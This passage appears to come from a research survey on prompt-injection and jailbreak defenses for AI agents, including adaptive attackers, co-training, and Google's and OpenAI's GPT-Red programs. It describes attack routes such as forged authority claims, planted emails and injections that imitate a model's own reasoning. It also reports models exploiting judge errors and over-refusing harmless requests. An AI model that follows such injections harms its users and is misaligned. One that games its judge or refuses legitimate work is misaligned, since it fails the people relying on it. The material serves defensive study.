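Much of the protection reflected in Data Sentinel's 52 percent average comes from blocking nearly everything in certain kinds of task. When the model had to find a passage in a long document, utility fell from 100 to 8 percent, and PISmith succeeded 2 percent of the time. On short questions, utility was 99 percent, but PISmith succeeded 83 percent of the time. The average hides that the detector failed on both kinds of task, in different ways.

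PIGuard reduced utility by only two percentage points here, compared with 35 on AgentDojo. It raised more false alarms on AgentDojo, possibly because the text an agent gets from its tools often includes requests and instructions meant for somebody. Developers should therefore measure false alarms on their own agent's work rather than rely on a published figure.

Even a low false alarm rate can be a nuisance, because injections are presumably rare in most of what an agent reads. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 pages a day and one page in 10,000 contains an injection. A detector with a 1 percent false alarm rate would raise about ten false alarms a day, while a real injection would turn up once every ten days. With about 100 false alarms for each real attack, the user might well approve the real one out of habit.

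Chen and colleagues noticed that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, consistently asked for clarification before acting. They suggest that training models to confirm sensitive operations could be an effective defense. Confirming only those operations would interrupt the user less often than confirming every action. AgentDojo cannot measure this benefit because it expects the agent to act at once and has no way to handle requests for clarification.

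### Learning from failed attempts

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) examined how much an attacker gains by adapting. They wrote 21 scenarios, such as scoring a vendor or answering support tickets without revealing a code, and used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered the earlier ones, while the defender started afresh each time, as an agent does when a new user opens the same page.

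In the first round, attacks succeeded 0 to 1 percent of the time. By the fifteenth round, they had succeeded in 7.9 percent of contests against Claude, 9.5 percent against GPT-5.4 and 16.8 percent against Gemini. The rates were still rising when the rounds ended. The conference listing for this work by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range of 8.3 to 19.0 percent.

This increase depended on attackers learning from their earlier attempts. In three scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave attackers 15 attempts each. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while those without this information succeeded in none. Anyone who measured the success rate per try with an attacker that couldn't learn, then applied the formula for independent tries, would therefore have badly underestimated the danger in these scenarios.

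Memory also helped defenders in another comparison, where attackers succeeded in 57 percent of contests against defenders that started afresh and 31 percent against defenders that remembered earlier rounds. A developer who links suspicious attempts across sessions might get some of this benefit, but would have to recognize versions of the same attack across different visitors.

Some models also had specific weaknesses that don't show up in the averages. In one scenario of a larger follow-up, Claude revealed a password in half of the contests, compared with 10 percent for GPT-5.4 and 5 percent for Gemini. In another scenario, Gemini accepted forged claims of authority in 43 percent of contests, while Claude and GPT-5.4 almost never did. Jain and colleagues then added one paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to prefer the original task when later text contradicted it. Successful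 attacks fell from 23 out of 90 to none in two scenarios about authority, but stayed at 18 out of 45 in the password scenario. The attacker received no extra information about the new paragraph, though it could still adapt to the defender's replies.

Replaying old attacks gave results similar to RL-Hammer's. Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful contests. The messages worked again on the same model 67 percent of the time and on the other models 12 percent of the time. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, but those developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Testing a new model with a fixed collection of attacks can therefore make it look much safer than it would be against an attacker who had practiced on it.

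These defenders had no tools and only wrote answers, so the rates do not directly measure how often real agents would be hijacked. The attackers were also commercial models that sometimes refuse to write attacks. In a related competition, 20 teams built defenses around the same small open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and attack success rates differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst defenses. The instructions and software around a model can evidently matter a great deal.

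### Locating weaknesses for repair

Developers can learn from a success rate that an agent is vulnerable, but not which part of it to fix. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), developed mainly at Google, looks for the route by which an injection reaches the agent. It starts with an agent whose mailboxes, files or web sources may already contain injections, rather than writing its own, and makes realistic requests that lead the agent to read as much of this material as possible. Another model inspects the record of what the agent read and did. When PI-Hunter finds an injection, it reports the contaminated source and the tool that retrieved it, then temporarily blocks that route to look for others.

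He and colleagues planted injections in AgentDojo and compared PI-Hunter with an ordinary agent told to look for them. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and the strongest type of injection, PI-Hunter found 83 percent of the contaminated sources and the ordinary agent found 26 percent. About one in five of the sources PI-Hunter reported was clean. The improvement was smaller with other models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the rate rose from 52 to 68 percent.

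PI-Hunter also found injections in agents that already had defenses. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it located 48 percent of contaminated sources with no defense, 46 percent with Spotlighting, 42 percent with MELON and 30 percent with PIGuard. The lower figures are hard to interpret, because a defense that blocks an injection also removes the behavior that would have revealed it. The injections PI-Hunter did find show that some planted text still got through the defenses.

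He and colleagues have not tested PI-Hunter on live systems, and they leave permanent repairs to the developer. Those repairs could protect the agent for longer than deleting the injected text would. If an audit shows that an agent follows instructions in calendar invitations from strangers, the developer can stop it from reading those invitations while it has access to email, which would also block injections that nobody has written yet.

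## Research experiments that train attacker and defender together

Defenses trained on a fixed collection of attacks have mostly failed once an attacker adapted to them. In response, researchers have tried several forms of co-training, in which the attacker keeps learning too. They have mostly used small open models, which are practical to retrain many times.

Some of these experiments concern jailbreaks. Self-RedTeam, first released in June 2025, uses one model as both attacker and defender (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*). AdvGame trains two separate models at the same time (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*). AdvGRPO, built at Microsoft, switches between training the attacker and training the defender every ten steps (Bullwinkel, Kim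 and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Attack and Defend*).

Other experiments concern prompt injection. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ARLAS, a Google system that trains an agent against every earlier version of its attacker. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a search program as the attacker and makes small updates to the defender after each search. The method in *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps past versions of both sides in use, then trains the defender on verified examples of good behavior. The newest design, in *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), also adjusts the tasks as the agent improves.

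### Moves and rewards

In ARLAS, the agent performs a task on a simulated website, such as booking the cheapest flight. Its prompt includes invented personal details, such as a password, that the attacker cannot see. Before each of the agent's actions, the attacker reads the task and the page, then writes a passage that software inserts into the page. The agent then reads the altered page and acts. The game ends when the agent leaks a personal detail, finishes the task or has taken five actions.

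If the agent leaks something, the attacker's reward is +1 and the agent's is −1. If the agent finishes the task, the agent gets +1 and the attacker gets −1. If neither happens, both get −1.

The two models play each task 16 times, and the training algorithm makes the moves from above-average games more likely. If all 16 games end the same way, none is above average and the models learn nothing from that task. This is a problem early on, when a weak attacker loses every time. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained both models on successful games played by larger models. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their attacker alone first. Otherwise the defender dominated, because blocking weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones.

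CoER's attacker gets more information than ARLAS's. After one injection, it receives the agent's visible actions and can use them to write the next, but it has no access to the agent's private reasoning or standing instructions.

The defender also needs a reward for finishing harmless tasks, because an agent that refuses to do anything is perfectly safe. In CoER, the defender gets 1 for finishing the task without being hijacked, −0.2 for doing neither, and −1 for being hijacked, even if it also finishes the task. If *S* is the share of tasks it finishes safely and *A* is the share in which it is hijacked, its average reward is

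1.2*S* − 0.8*A* − 0.2

An agent that refuses everything averages −0.2, while one that finishes 80 percent of its tasks safely and is hijacked in the other 20 percent averages 0.6.

These numbers also determine how cautious the agent should be. If an agent that carries on will either finish safely or be hijacked, giving up earns a higher expected reward only when the chance of a hijacking is above 60 percent. That threshold would be reckless for an agent that handles payments, so its developer would want a larger penalty for being hijacked. CoDeL's rewards encourage more caution, with −8 for obeying an injection, +2 for refusing one and +1.2 for a step that advances the user's task.

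When Yang and colleagues removed the reward for progress, the share of tasks that the agent finished safely under attack fell from 83 to 49 percent. Attack success also rose, from 4 to 12 percent.

In the jailbreak games, the attacker starts with a harmful request and looks for a wording that the defender will answer. In Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, the attacker also rewrites harmless requests and wins if the defender refuses them, so a defender that refuses everything loses every game that starts with a harmless request. AdvGRPO's attacker rewrites only harmful requests. The defender receives harmless ones directly and earns a separate reward for answering them helpfully.

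### Whether the game is zero-sum

Liu and colleagues made Self-RedTeam's main rewards zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses, because this allows a simple proof about safety. The proof concerns an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose the defender always scores zero for a refusal and below zero for a harmful answer. The defender can guarantee a score of zero by refusing everything, so its score at equilibrium cannot be negative. If some prompt produced a harmful answer, the attacker could send that prompt every time and make the defender's score negative. So at equilibrium no prompt produces a harmful answer.

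This result is weaker than it sounds because "harmful" means whatever the scoring model marks as harmful, and training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching one exactly is difficult in practice.

Paulus and colleagues argue that a zero-sum game also makes the attacker's job too easy. The defender scores badly for gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. In a zero-sum game the attacker then scores well, so it can win by confusing the defender without finding a real jailbreak. In AdvGame, the attacker scores only if the defender gives a helpful answer to a harmful request or a polite refusal to a harmless one, so gibberish is a bad result for both sides.

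The AdvGame paper objects to zero-sum rewards. It also objects to using one model as both attacker and defender, on the grounds that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is not a safe defender. One version of AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam mainly in using separate models and rewards that are not zero-sum. Its attack success rate was 22 percent on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, compared with 41 percent for Self-RedTeam. On two other collections the difference was only two to five percentage points. The experiment changed the models and the rewards at the same time, so it does not show how much the zero-sum rewards mattered.

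Wang and colleagues call ARLAS a zero-sum game, but under its rules both sides lose a point when the agent fails at its task without leaking anything. The attacker therefore gains nothing from just disrupting the agent. In AdvSim2Real, disruption is the attacker's goal, which makes it harder to tell a successful attack from an ordinary mistake. Hashmi and colleagues solve this by recording a run in which the agent succeeds, replaying it up to a chosen point, and adding the injection there. The attacker earns a reward only if the agent then fails.

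### Results on jailbreaks

All three jailbreak teams trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model with about 7 billion parameters. The table gives each team's own results before and after training. HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN are fixed collections of jailbreak prompts. The last column covers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| System | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, DAN | Harmless requests answered |
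|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 28% → 16% | 86% → 49% | 39% → 22% | 99% → 98% |
| AdvGame | 32% → 5% | 70% → 9% | 36% → 10% | 100% → 94% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 19% → 8% | 86% → 32% | 39% → 26% | 99% → 96% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 19% → 5% | 86% → 21% | 39% → 24% | 99% → 89% |

The starting figures differ even though the model is the same, because the teams used different judges and settings, and this can make comparisons between systems misleading. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their defender answered 96 percent of the harmless requests in another test, XSTest, compared with 81 percent for AdvGame. But they took AdvGame's figure from Paulus and colleagues, who had measured only 82 percent for the untrained model. Neither method changed this score much.

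Training hardly changed the models' general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, AdvGame's model scored 71.8 percent both before and after training, and AdvGRPO's scores fell by at most 0.2 points.

The results on other models were more mixed. Self-RedTeam worked on models from 3 to 14 billion parameters, and on the largest it cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 74 to 37 percent. AdvGame also made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B much safer on most tests, but the model answered 70 percent of harmless WildJailbreak requests, down from 99 percent.

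Both teams also tried adaptive attacks. Against Self-RedTeam's 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate of PAIR, a program that keeps rewriting a prompt, fell from 31 to 19 percent. The rate for X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, fell only from 88 to 80 percent. AdvGame's attacker had produced only readable text in training. Against AdvGame's model, PAIR's success rate fell from 45 to 7 percent, while the rate for GCG, which uses gradients to find strings that are often unreadable, fell only from 62 to 25 percent.

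Only some of these improvements come from having an attacker that learns. Liu and colleagues compared co-training with training on fixed attacks, using the 14-billion-parameter model and the same supplementary training for both. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 37 percent with co-training and 51 percent with fixed attacks. On DAN, the two rates were almost the same.

In a similar test, Paulus and colleagues kept AdvGame's attacker from getting better at jailbreaks. Attack success rose from 9 to 17 percent on WildJailbreak but barely changed on HarmBench. AdvGame's judge normally compares two responses and picks the better one. When it instead scored each response separately, attack success rose to 31 percent on WildJailbreak and from 5 to 14 percent on HarmBench. In these tests, letting the attacker learn helped the defense, but having the judge compare responses helped more.

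Co-training takes fairly little compute at this scale. Self-RedTeam took 44 to 48 percent longer than training on fixed attacks, and AdvGame's training runs lasted at most two days on 16 processors.

### Results on prompt injection

The injection experiments differ more in how they were tested. ARLAS and CoER were tested both against their own final attackers and on public benchmarks. One of those benchmarks, AgentLAB, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to write adaptive attacks.

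| System and defender | Test | Attack success | Tasks finished safely under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARLAS, Gemma 3 12B | Its own last attacker | 55% → 37% | 15% → 33% |
| ARLAS, Gemma 3 12B | AgentDojo | 6.3% → 5.4% | 24% → 26% |
| ARLAS, Qwen3 14B | Its own last attacker | 12% → 17% | 30% → 38% |
| ARLAS, Qwen3 14B | AgentDojo | 1.6% → 1.4% | 30% → 31% |
| CoDeL, Qwen2.5-7B | AgentDojo | 36% → 4% | 43% → 83% |
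| CoDeL, Llama 3.1 8B | AgentDojo | 19% → 5% | 68% → 80% |
| CoER, Qwen3.5-9B | Its own attacker | 41% → 0.2% | 40% → 76% |
| CoER, Qwen3.5-9B | AgentLAB | 37% → 14% | 38% → 77% |

In ARLAS, the attacker improved faster than the agent. Wang and colleagues paired attackers and agents from five stages of training. When both came from the same stage, attack success on Gemma rose from 2 percent before training to 22, 24, 31 and then 37 percent. The Gemma agent did improve, as the last attacker succeeded 55 percent of the time against the original model but 37 percent against the trained one. On Qwen3, the trained agent did slightly worse than the original against the last attacker. The gains on AgentDojo, which was not used in training, were very small, though Qwen3 had little room to improve.

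In CoDeL, the defender gained the advantage. Yang and colleagues had found that rewriting 48 AgentDojo attacks to be less abrupt, so that the agent went off course several steps later, raised their success rate against Meta SecAlign from 6 to 21 percent. CoDeL's search therefore favors successful attacks that take longer to show an effect. Over ten rounds, the attacks' success rate fell from 29 to 3 percent. When Yang and colleagues kept the defender fixed, it rose from 27 to 66 percent, so the search was able to find better attacks. The defender may have won partly because it is retrained every round, while the language model that writes CoDeL's attacks never changes.

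An agent trained against a fixed set of attacks, rather than attacks found by search, ended with an attack success rate of 10 percent on AgentDojo instead of 4 percent. It also completed fewer of its ordinary tasks.

CoER has the lowest attack success rate of these systems, but most of the reduction came after the co-training. Training the agent on fixed templates brought its attacker's success rate from 41 to 31 percent, and co-training brought it to 26 percent. Zhang and colleagues then had the trained attackers target two larger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They trained the small model to imitate those runs in which software confirmed that the larger model had finished its task and resisted the attack. This reduced the attacker's success rate to 0.2 percent.

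In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by varying both the attacks used to collect the demonstrations and the model that received them.

| Starting model | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under co-trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 6% |
| Co-trained | 9% | 0.25% |

Even the worst of these combinations, which involved no co-training, did better than co-training alone. Co-training still helped by giving the small model a better starting point and supplying stronger attacks for the demonstrations. But the small model was also learning from much stronger models. Only 0.4 percent of the same attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, which had none of this training. A developer whose own model is already the strongest available would have no stronger model for it to learn from.

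The demonstrations also helped much less against an unfamiliar attacker. On AgentLAB, co-training reduced attack success from 37 to 16 percent, and the demonstrations reduced it further only to 14 percent.

AdvSim2Real trains a web agent with 4 billion parameters inside a simulation, in which another model predicts what each page will show next. A task that the agent always completes teaches it nothing, so the system generates tasks that the agent completes about half of the time. After training, the agent completed 81 percent of test tasks with no attack, up from 75 percent, and 31 percent under attack by Kimi-K3, up from 23 percent. Kimi-K3 is a much stronger model that took no part in the training. When the simulator adds an injection, it sometimes removes a button that the task requires, so some of the remaining failures may not be the agent's fault, though Hashmi and colleagues did not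 check how many.

### How the training goes wrong

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever works first, so an attacker can settle on one tactic and stop trying others. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86 percent of its attacks used the same tactic. When the defender was also learning, no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent of attacks, presumably because each tactic stopped working as the defender adapted.

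AdvGRPO's attacker narrowed to a few ways of framing its requests, even though it was trained together with the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this may explain why their defender remained weak on DAN. They tried two methods to keep the attacker's output varied, but these mostly changed its wording, not its strategy. They propose rewarding the attacker for strategies it has not used recently.

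Even a reward for helpfulness does not fully prevent excessive refusals. Self-RedTeam has the model reason privately before it answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered 94 percent of the harmless WildJailbreak requests with this step and 53 percent without it. Some other safety methods did far worse. Liu and colleagues tested one that reduced the share of harmless XSTest requests the same model answered from 92 to 0.4 percent.

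An agent that trains only against the latest attacker may lose its resistance to earlier attacks, which the attacker can then reuse. The two sides could repeat the same strategies without either improving overall. ARLAS avoids this by choosing the agent's opponent at random from all earlier attackers. In a comparison of training methods, this lowered the last attacker's success rate against Gemma from 41 to 34 percent. On AgentDojo, the version trained without past attackers was no safer than the original model.

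Zhang and colleagues also have the attacker practice against past defenders. In CoER, 40 percent of the games with injections pair the current attacker with the current defender, 50 percent include a past version of one side, and the rest use fixed templates. Including past opponents reduced attack success only from 28 to 26 percent, so forgetting earlier attacks was probably not the co-trained defender's main weakness.

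Jailbreak experiments usually need a model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and both the attacker and the defender can learn to exploit its mistakes. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the defender no reward when it answered an English request largely in a non-Latin script, because such answers could fool the judge. They also gave the attacker no reward when it answered the harmful request itself instead of trying to get the defender to answer.

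High scores during training can be misleading. When AdvGame's judge scored each response separately instead of comparing pairs, the scores looked better, but the defender was less safe on the benchmarks. Liu and colleagues checked for this by training with one judge and testing with another. Scores from the second judge also improved, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned the first judge's quirks, though both judges could share blind spots.

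Software can judge many injection attacks more reliably. CoER's checks examine which tools the agent called and what changed as a result. ARLAS checks whether the user's details appear in the agent's actions, which is simple but could miss details the agent reworded. AdvSim2Real uses a model as the judge, and that model reads the same untrusted pages as the agent, so an injection could in principle mislead it too.

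### Attackers from outside the training

A defender's results against the attacker it trained with are weak evidence of how it would perform against other attackers. The best test would be for an independent team to train a new attacker against the finished defender. No such test appears to have been published for ARLAS, CoDeL, CoER or AdvSim2Real, although the last three have been public for only a few months.

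Zhang and colleagues did part of this test themselves by freezing CoER's final defender and continuing to train one of its attackers against it. The attacker's success rate never exceeded 0.6 percent in cases where the agent reached the injection. In another test, four attackers saved during training each made two attempts at every case. At least one of the eight attempts succeeded in 5 percent of cases, compared with 0.25 percent for a single attempt. But all of these attackers were built on the same Qwen model as the defender and came from the same training process. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of attacker could find weaknesses these missed.

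Attack programs written by other researchers have done better. GPT-5.4 succeeded 14 percent of the time against CoER on AgentLAB. Yang and colleagues tested CoDeL with AutoDojo and ASPI, two sets of attacks that adapt to the defense. These succeeded 8 and 12 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for AgentDojo's standard attacks. They succeeded more often against the other defenses tested, including Meta SecAlign (19 and 17 percent). But each defender's developers ran the tests, and the attack programs may have had fewer attempts than a determined attacker would make.

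For jailbreaks, the nearest thing to an independent test is Paulus and colleagues' comparison of Self-RedTeam with AdvGame. They used the 7-billion-parameter model that Self-RedTeam's developers had released. PAIR succeeded 37 percent of the time, down from 45 percent on the original model, a smaller improvement than the fall from 31 to 19 percent that Liu and colleagues reported. They found no improvement against DAN. GCG's success rate fell from 62 to 23 percent, slightly lower than on AdvGame's model. The released model may have been an earlier version, and the judges differed, so the weaker results against PAIR and DAN do not show that the original results were wrong. Paulus and colleagues used existing attack programs with their standard settings and did not train a new attacker for Self-RedTeam.

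Zhang and colleagues also tested their injection attacker on two models it had not trained against, both co-trained by other teams to resist jailbreaks. One came from *MAGIC*, in which an attacker learns to disguise harmful requests while a defender learns to refuse them. The injection attacker hijacked the *MAGIC* model 19 percent of the time and the other model 2 percent. But even with no attack, the *MAGIC* model finished only 25 percent of its tasks and the other model 8 percent, so some attacks probably failed because the models could hardly use their tools.

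The missing tests matter because Meta SecAlign also looked very safe until researchers including Chen and colleagues trained attackers against it. Co-training should make a defender harder to break, since the defender has already faced an attacker that adapts. But no one has shown that a rate as low as CoER's 0.2 percent would hold against an attacker that is built on a different model and can learn from thousands of attempts. It is also unclear how well these methods work on larger models, since none of the defenders had more than 14 billion parameters. OpenAI has used co-training on a much larger scale with GPT-Red.

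## Company programs that attack and retrain their own agents

Google and OpenAI both run automated attackers against their own agents and retrain the agents on what the attackers find. Both companies have far more computing power for this than the academic teams that have tried co-training. They can also deploy the retrained model to every user, and they decide which results to publish.

### Google's program for Gemini

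*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google tests its Gemini models. Gemini can use tools to work with a user's private data, but some of those tools also bring in text that strangers wrote. Google therefore attacks Gemini with several automated methods that revise their injections based on how the model behaves. It then fine-tunes Gemini on such attacks to teach it to ignore the planted instruction and carry on with the user's request.

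In the Gemini study, defenses that did well against static attacks did much worse against adaptive ones. Nasr, who worked on the study, found a similar gap in twelve published defenses later that year. Nasr has since worked on OpenAI's GPT-Red.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google uses each new attack to improve the defenses of Workspace, its suite of email and office software. The attacks come from Google's own testers, its automated attackers, outside researchers who earn rewards for reporting them, and public reports. Staff reproduce and catalog each attack, and a system called Simula then generates variants. Google retrains its detectors on some of the variants and keeps the rest for testing. It also uses similar material to train Gemini.

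Retraining takes time, so Google also has defenses that it can change by editing a configuration, such as rules that remove suspicious links or make the agent ask the user before acting. These rules can block a known attack during retraining. Since attackers profit until the developer responds, a crude rule can be worth having even if they soon get around it.

Google measures the effect of a repair by simulating attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with the defense on and then off. Gavish reports that Gemini has become much better at ignoring injections without losing efficiency at routine work, but gives no success rates. Google tests the retrained detectors on variants of the same cataloged attacks that supply their training data. A good score would show that the detectors recognize new versions of known attacks, but it would be weaker evidence that they recognize kinds of attack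 that nobody has reported yet.

### OpenAI's find-and-patch loop for Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In agent mode, a model looks at pages, clicks and types in the user's browser, which may be logged in to email or a bank. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that the company trained by reinforcement learning to hijack this agent.

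While writing an injection, OpenAI's internal attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can repeat this several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI does not disclose the reasoning records to users, so an outsider sees only how the agent behaved. The internal attacker can also read why the agent ignored a draft, which gives it much more information for revising the draft. OpenAI calls this an "asymmetric advantage" and hopes it will let the internal attacker find weaknesses before anyone else does.

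The attacker learned to make the agent carry out harmful tasks that take tens or even hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's demonstration, the user asks for an out-of-office reply. While preparing it, the agent comes across a planted email and sends the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports.

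When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it, giving priority to the attacks that currently work. One such discovery prompted the update announced in the post, and all Atlas users already had the retrained agent by then. The attack records can also expose faults outside the model, such as in the monitoring or the agent's standing instructions. OpenAI can also imitate new techniques it sees outsiders using and put the results through the same loop.

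The post contains no success rates, so it is hard to judge how much safer the update made Atlas. OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and wrote that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It says it aims to keep making attacks more difficult and costly. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts that a task doesn't require, and to avoid broad requests such as asking it to handle an inbox however it thinks best.

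### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, extends this approach from a browser to many kinds of agent. Wallace and colleagues started with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it as an attacker. The training took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, which they say makes it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI separates GPT-Red from the models it releases to keep its skills away from real attackers.

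The threat model lets GPT-Red alter only a single tool response, such as one search result, or a few unprivileged files, such as market reports that the agent has downloaded to make slides. It may not change anything the agent has good reason to trust, such as a file of the user's standing instructions. Software and other models check each attack, and GPT-Red gets no reward for one that breaks the rules. Without these checks, it could learn to win by changing things that no real attacker could reach.

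GPT-Red gets more information than most attackers would have. It typically sees the user's latest message and the original text where its injection will go. It can test drafts on the agent a limited number of times, and sometimes sees everything the agent did in response. Often it also sees the probability of each token in the agent's output, which can indicate that a failed draft came close to working. Someone who leaves a comment on a web page has none of this, although an attacker with a subscription could get part of it by practicing on their own account.

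Each training round starts from a task OpenAI already had for teaching ordinary skills, such as searching the web, reading email or fixing code. The system picks a defender, a place for the injection and an attack goal, such as leaking a password or deleting a folder. GPT-Red drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. The defender then continues its task from the point where it reads the injection. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the attack goal, and the defender earns one if it ignores the injection and finishes the task. The training algorithm then updates both models.

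Reusing ordinary tasks gives OpenAI far more practice material than human testers could write. Whenever OpenAI trains its agents in a new skill, it can turn the same tasks into practice for GPT-Red, so the practice keeps up with changes to the product.

In one experiment by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker with no special training succeeded more often when it could build on its earlier attempts than when it used the same number of queries on separate attempts. The difference grew with the number of queries. Jain and colleagues had found a similar effect when they hid earlier attempts from their attackers.

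In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of tactics, as some attackers had in the smaller co-training experiments. The team therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders at once, including some that were very robust to different types of attack. A tactic that works on one defender may fail on another, so the attacker does better if it probes for each defender's weaknesses. In a test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that broke one model did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor them.

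In smaller experiments on direct injection, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a tactic, then recovered when the attacker found a new one. Wallace and colleagues also paired attackers and defenders from different stages of training. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so there was little sign that the attacker forgot old tactics as it learned new ones.

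In the same experiments, defenders trained against a learning attacker improved faster and became more robust than defenders trained against an attacker with fixed weights. This was true even when the fixed attacker could revise its drafts. Liu and colleagues had found that training against a learning attacker helped much smaller models, though the benefit varied from test to test.

### GPT-Red compared with people

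Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red outside its training by having it attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios they recreated from a public prompt injection contest in late 2025. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for people.

Part of this lead came from testing attacks on the target before submitting them. GPT-5.5, with no training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to submit a single untested attack. It did much better when it could first test drafts on GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red did better still.

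People outperformed an automated search in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, but that contest counted a scenario as broken if any entrant broke it, while OpenAI compared average success rates. A large crowd might therefore have broken more scenarios than the 13 percent suggests. The OpenAI team also cautions that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

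GPT-Red also attacked a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini in ten data-theft scenarios. An ordinary GPT-5.5 with the same tools made similar progress on the easier scenarios and then stalled, while GPT-Red went on to break harder ones. Keeping GPT-Red private may therefore do most to protect agents that are already fairly robust. Against weaker agents, an attacker might do nearly as well with a good public model, if the model agreed to help.

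The most realistic test involved Vendy, an agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practice on. Its goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to make Vendy order something worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the real system by posing as a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and tests of new safeguards were under way when it announced the result.

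This is good evidence that GPT-Red can break a live system it did not train on. However, the simulation closely matched the real agent, and few outsiders would have one that accurate. The method also fits Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument that an agent can't tell a true claim of authority from a false one by reading it. More training might make Vendy less likely to accept such claims, but ordinary software that checks who sent a message would be a more dependable fix.

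### Testing GPT-5.6 on unfamiliar attacks

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate injections and mixed them into the training of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had already used earlier versions of the attacker in training previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper but GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

GPT-5.6 would naturally do well against attacks like the ones it had practiced on, so Wallace and colleagues held some back. They did this in three ways:

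- They ran GPT-Red's attacks several times each against a defender and ranked them by how often they succeeded. The weaker half went into GPT-5.6's training, and the stronger half became a test.
- In each broad area of work, such as web search, they kept one whole dataset of tasks and scenarios out of training.
- They kept one entire area, coding agents with access to files and other tools, out of the injection training.

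The stronger half is a hard test, but it has the same attacker and kinds of task as the training data. The coding test is a better guide to whether resistance carries over to a different kind of work, though GPT-Red wrote those attacks too.

GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 percent and 89 percent of these attacks, depending on the held-out set. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers chose attacks that were strong or unfamiliar. Some of the tests are also ambiguous or contain grading errors, which can keep any model from scoring 100 percent. Resistance rose during training even though GPT-5.6 never saw these attacks, so it must have learned something more general than a list of known tricks, though its defense was still far from complete.

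The team also repeated the contest, with GPT-Red attacking each of OpenAI's models from GPT-5.3 onward. GPT-Red could practice on every model before submitting an attack. Its average success rate fell with each release and was below 4 percent against GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports more exact figures that OpenAI published later. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against the Sol version, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna.

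GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the original contest. The one apparent exception was a grading mistake. This is a weaker test because the attacks are static and their writers had practiced on older models.

The largest improvement was against a class of direct injections that imitate the model's own private reasoning, which may lead the model to treat the attacker's text as its own earlier conclusions. An early version of GPT-Red discovered these attacks, and Ye and colleagues independently found the same weakness in their work on role confusion. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2 percent of them, although OpenAI had trained it to follow the instruction hierarchy, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 percent. Across all of GPT-Red's direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 0.05 percent of the time.

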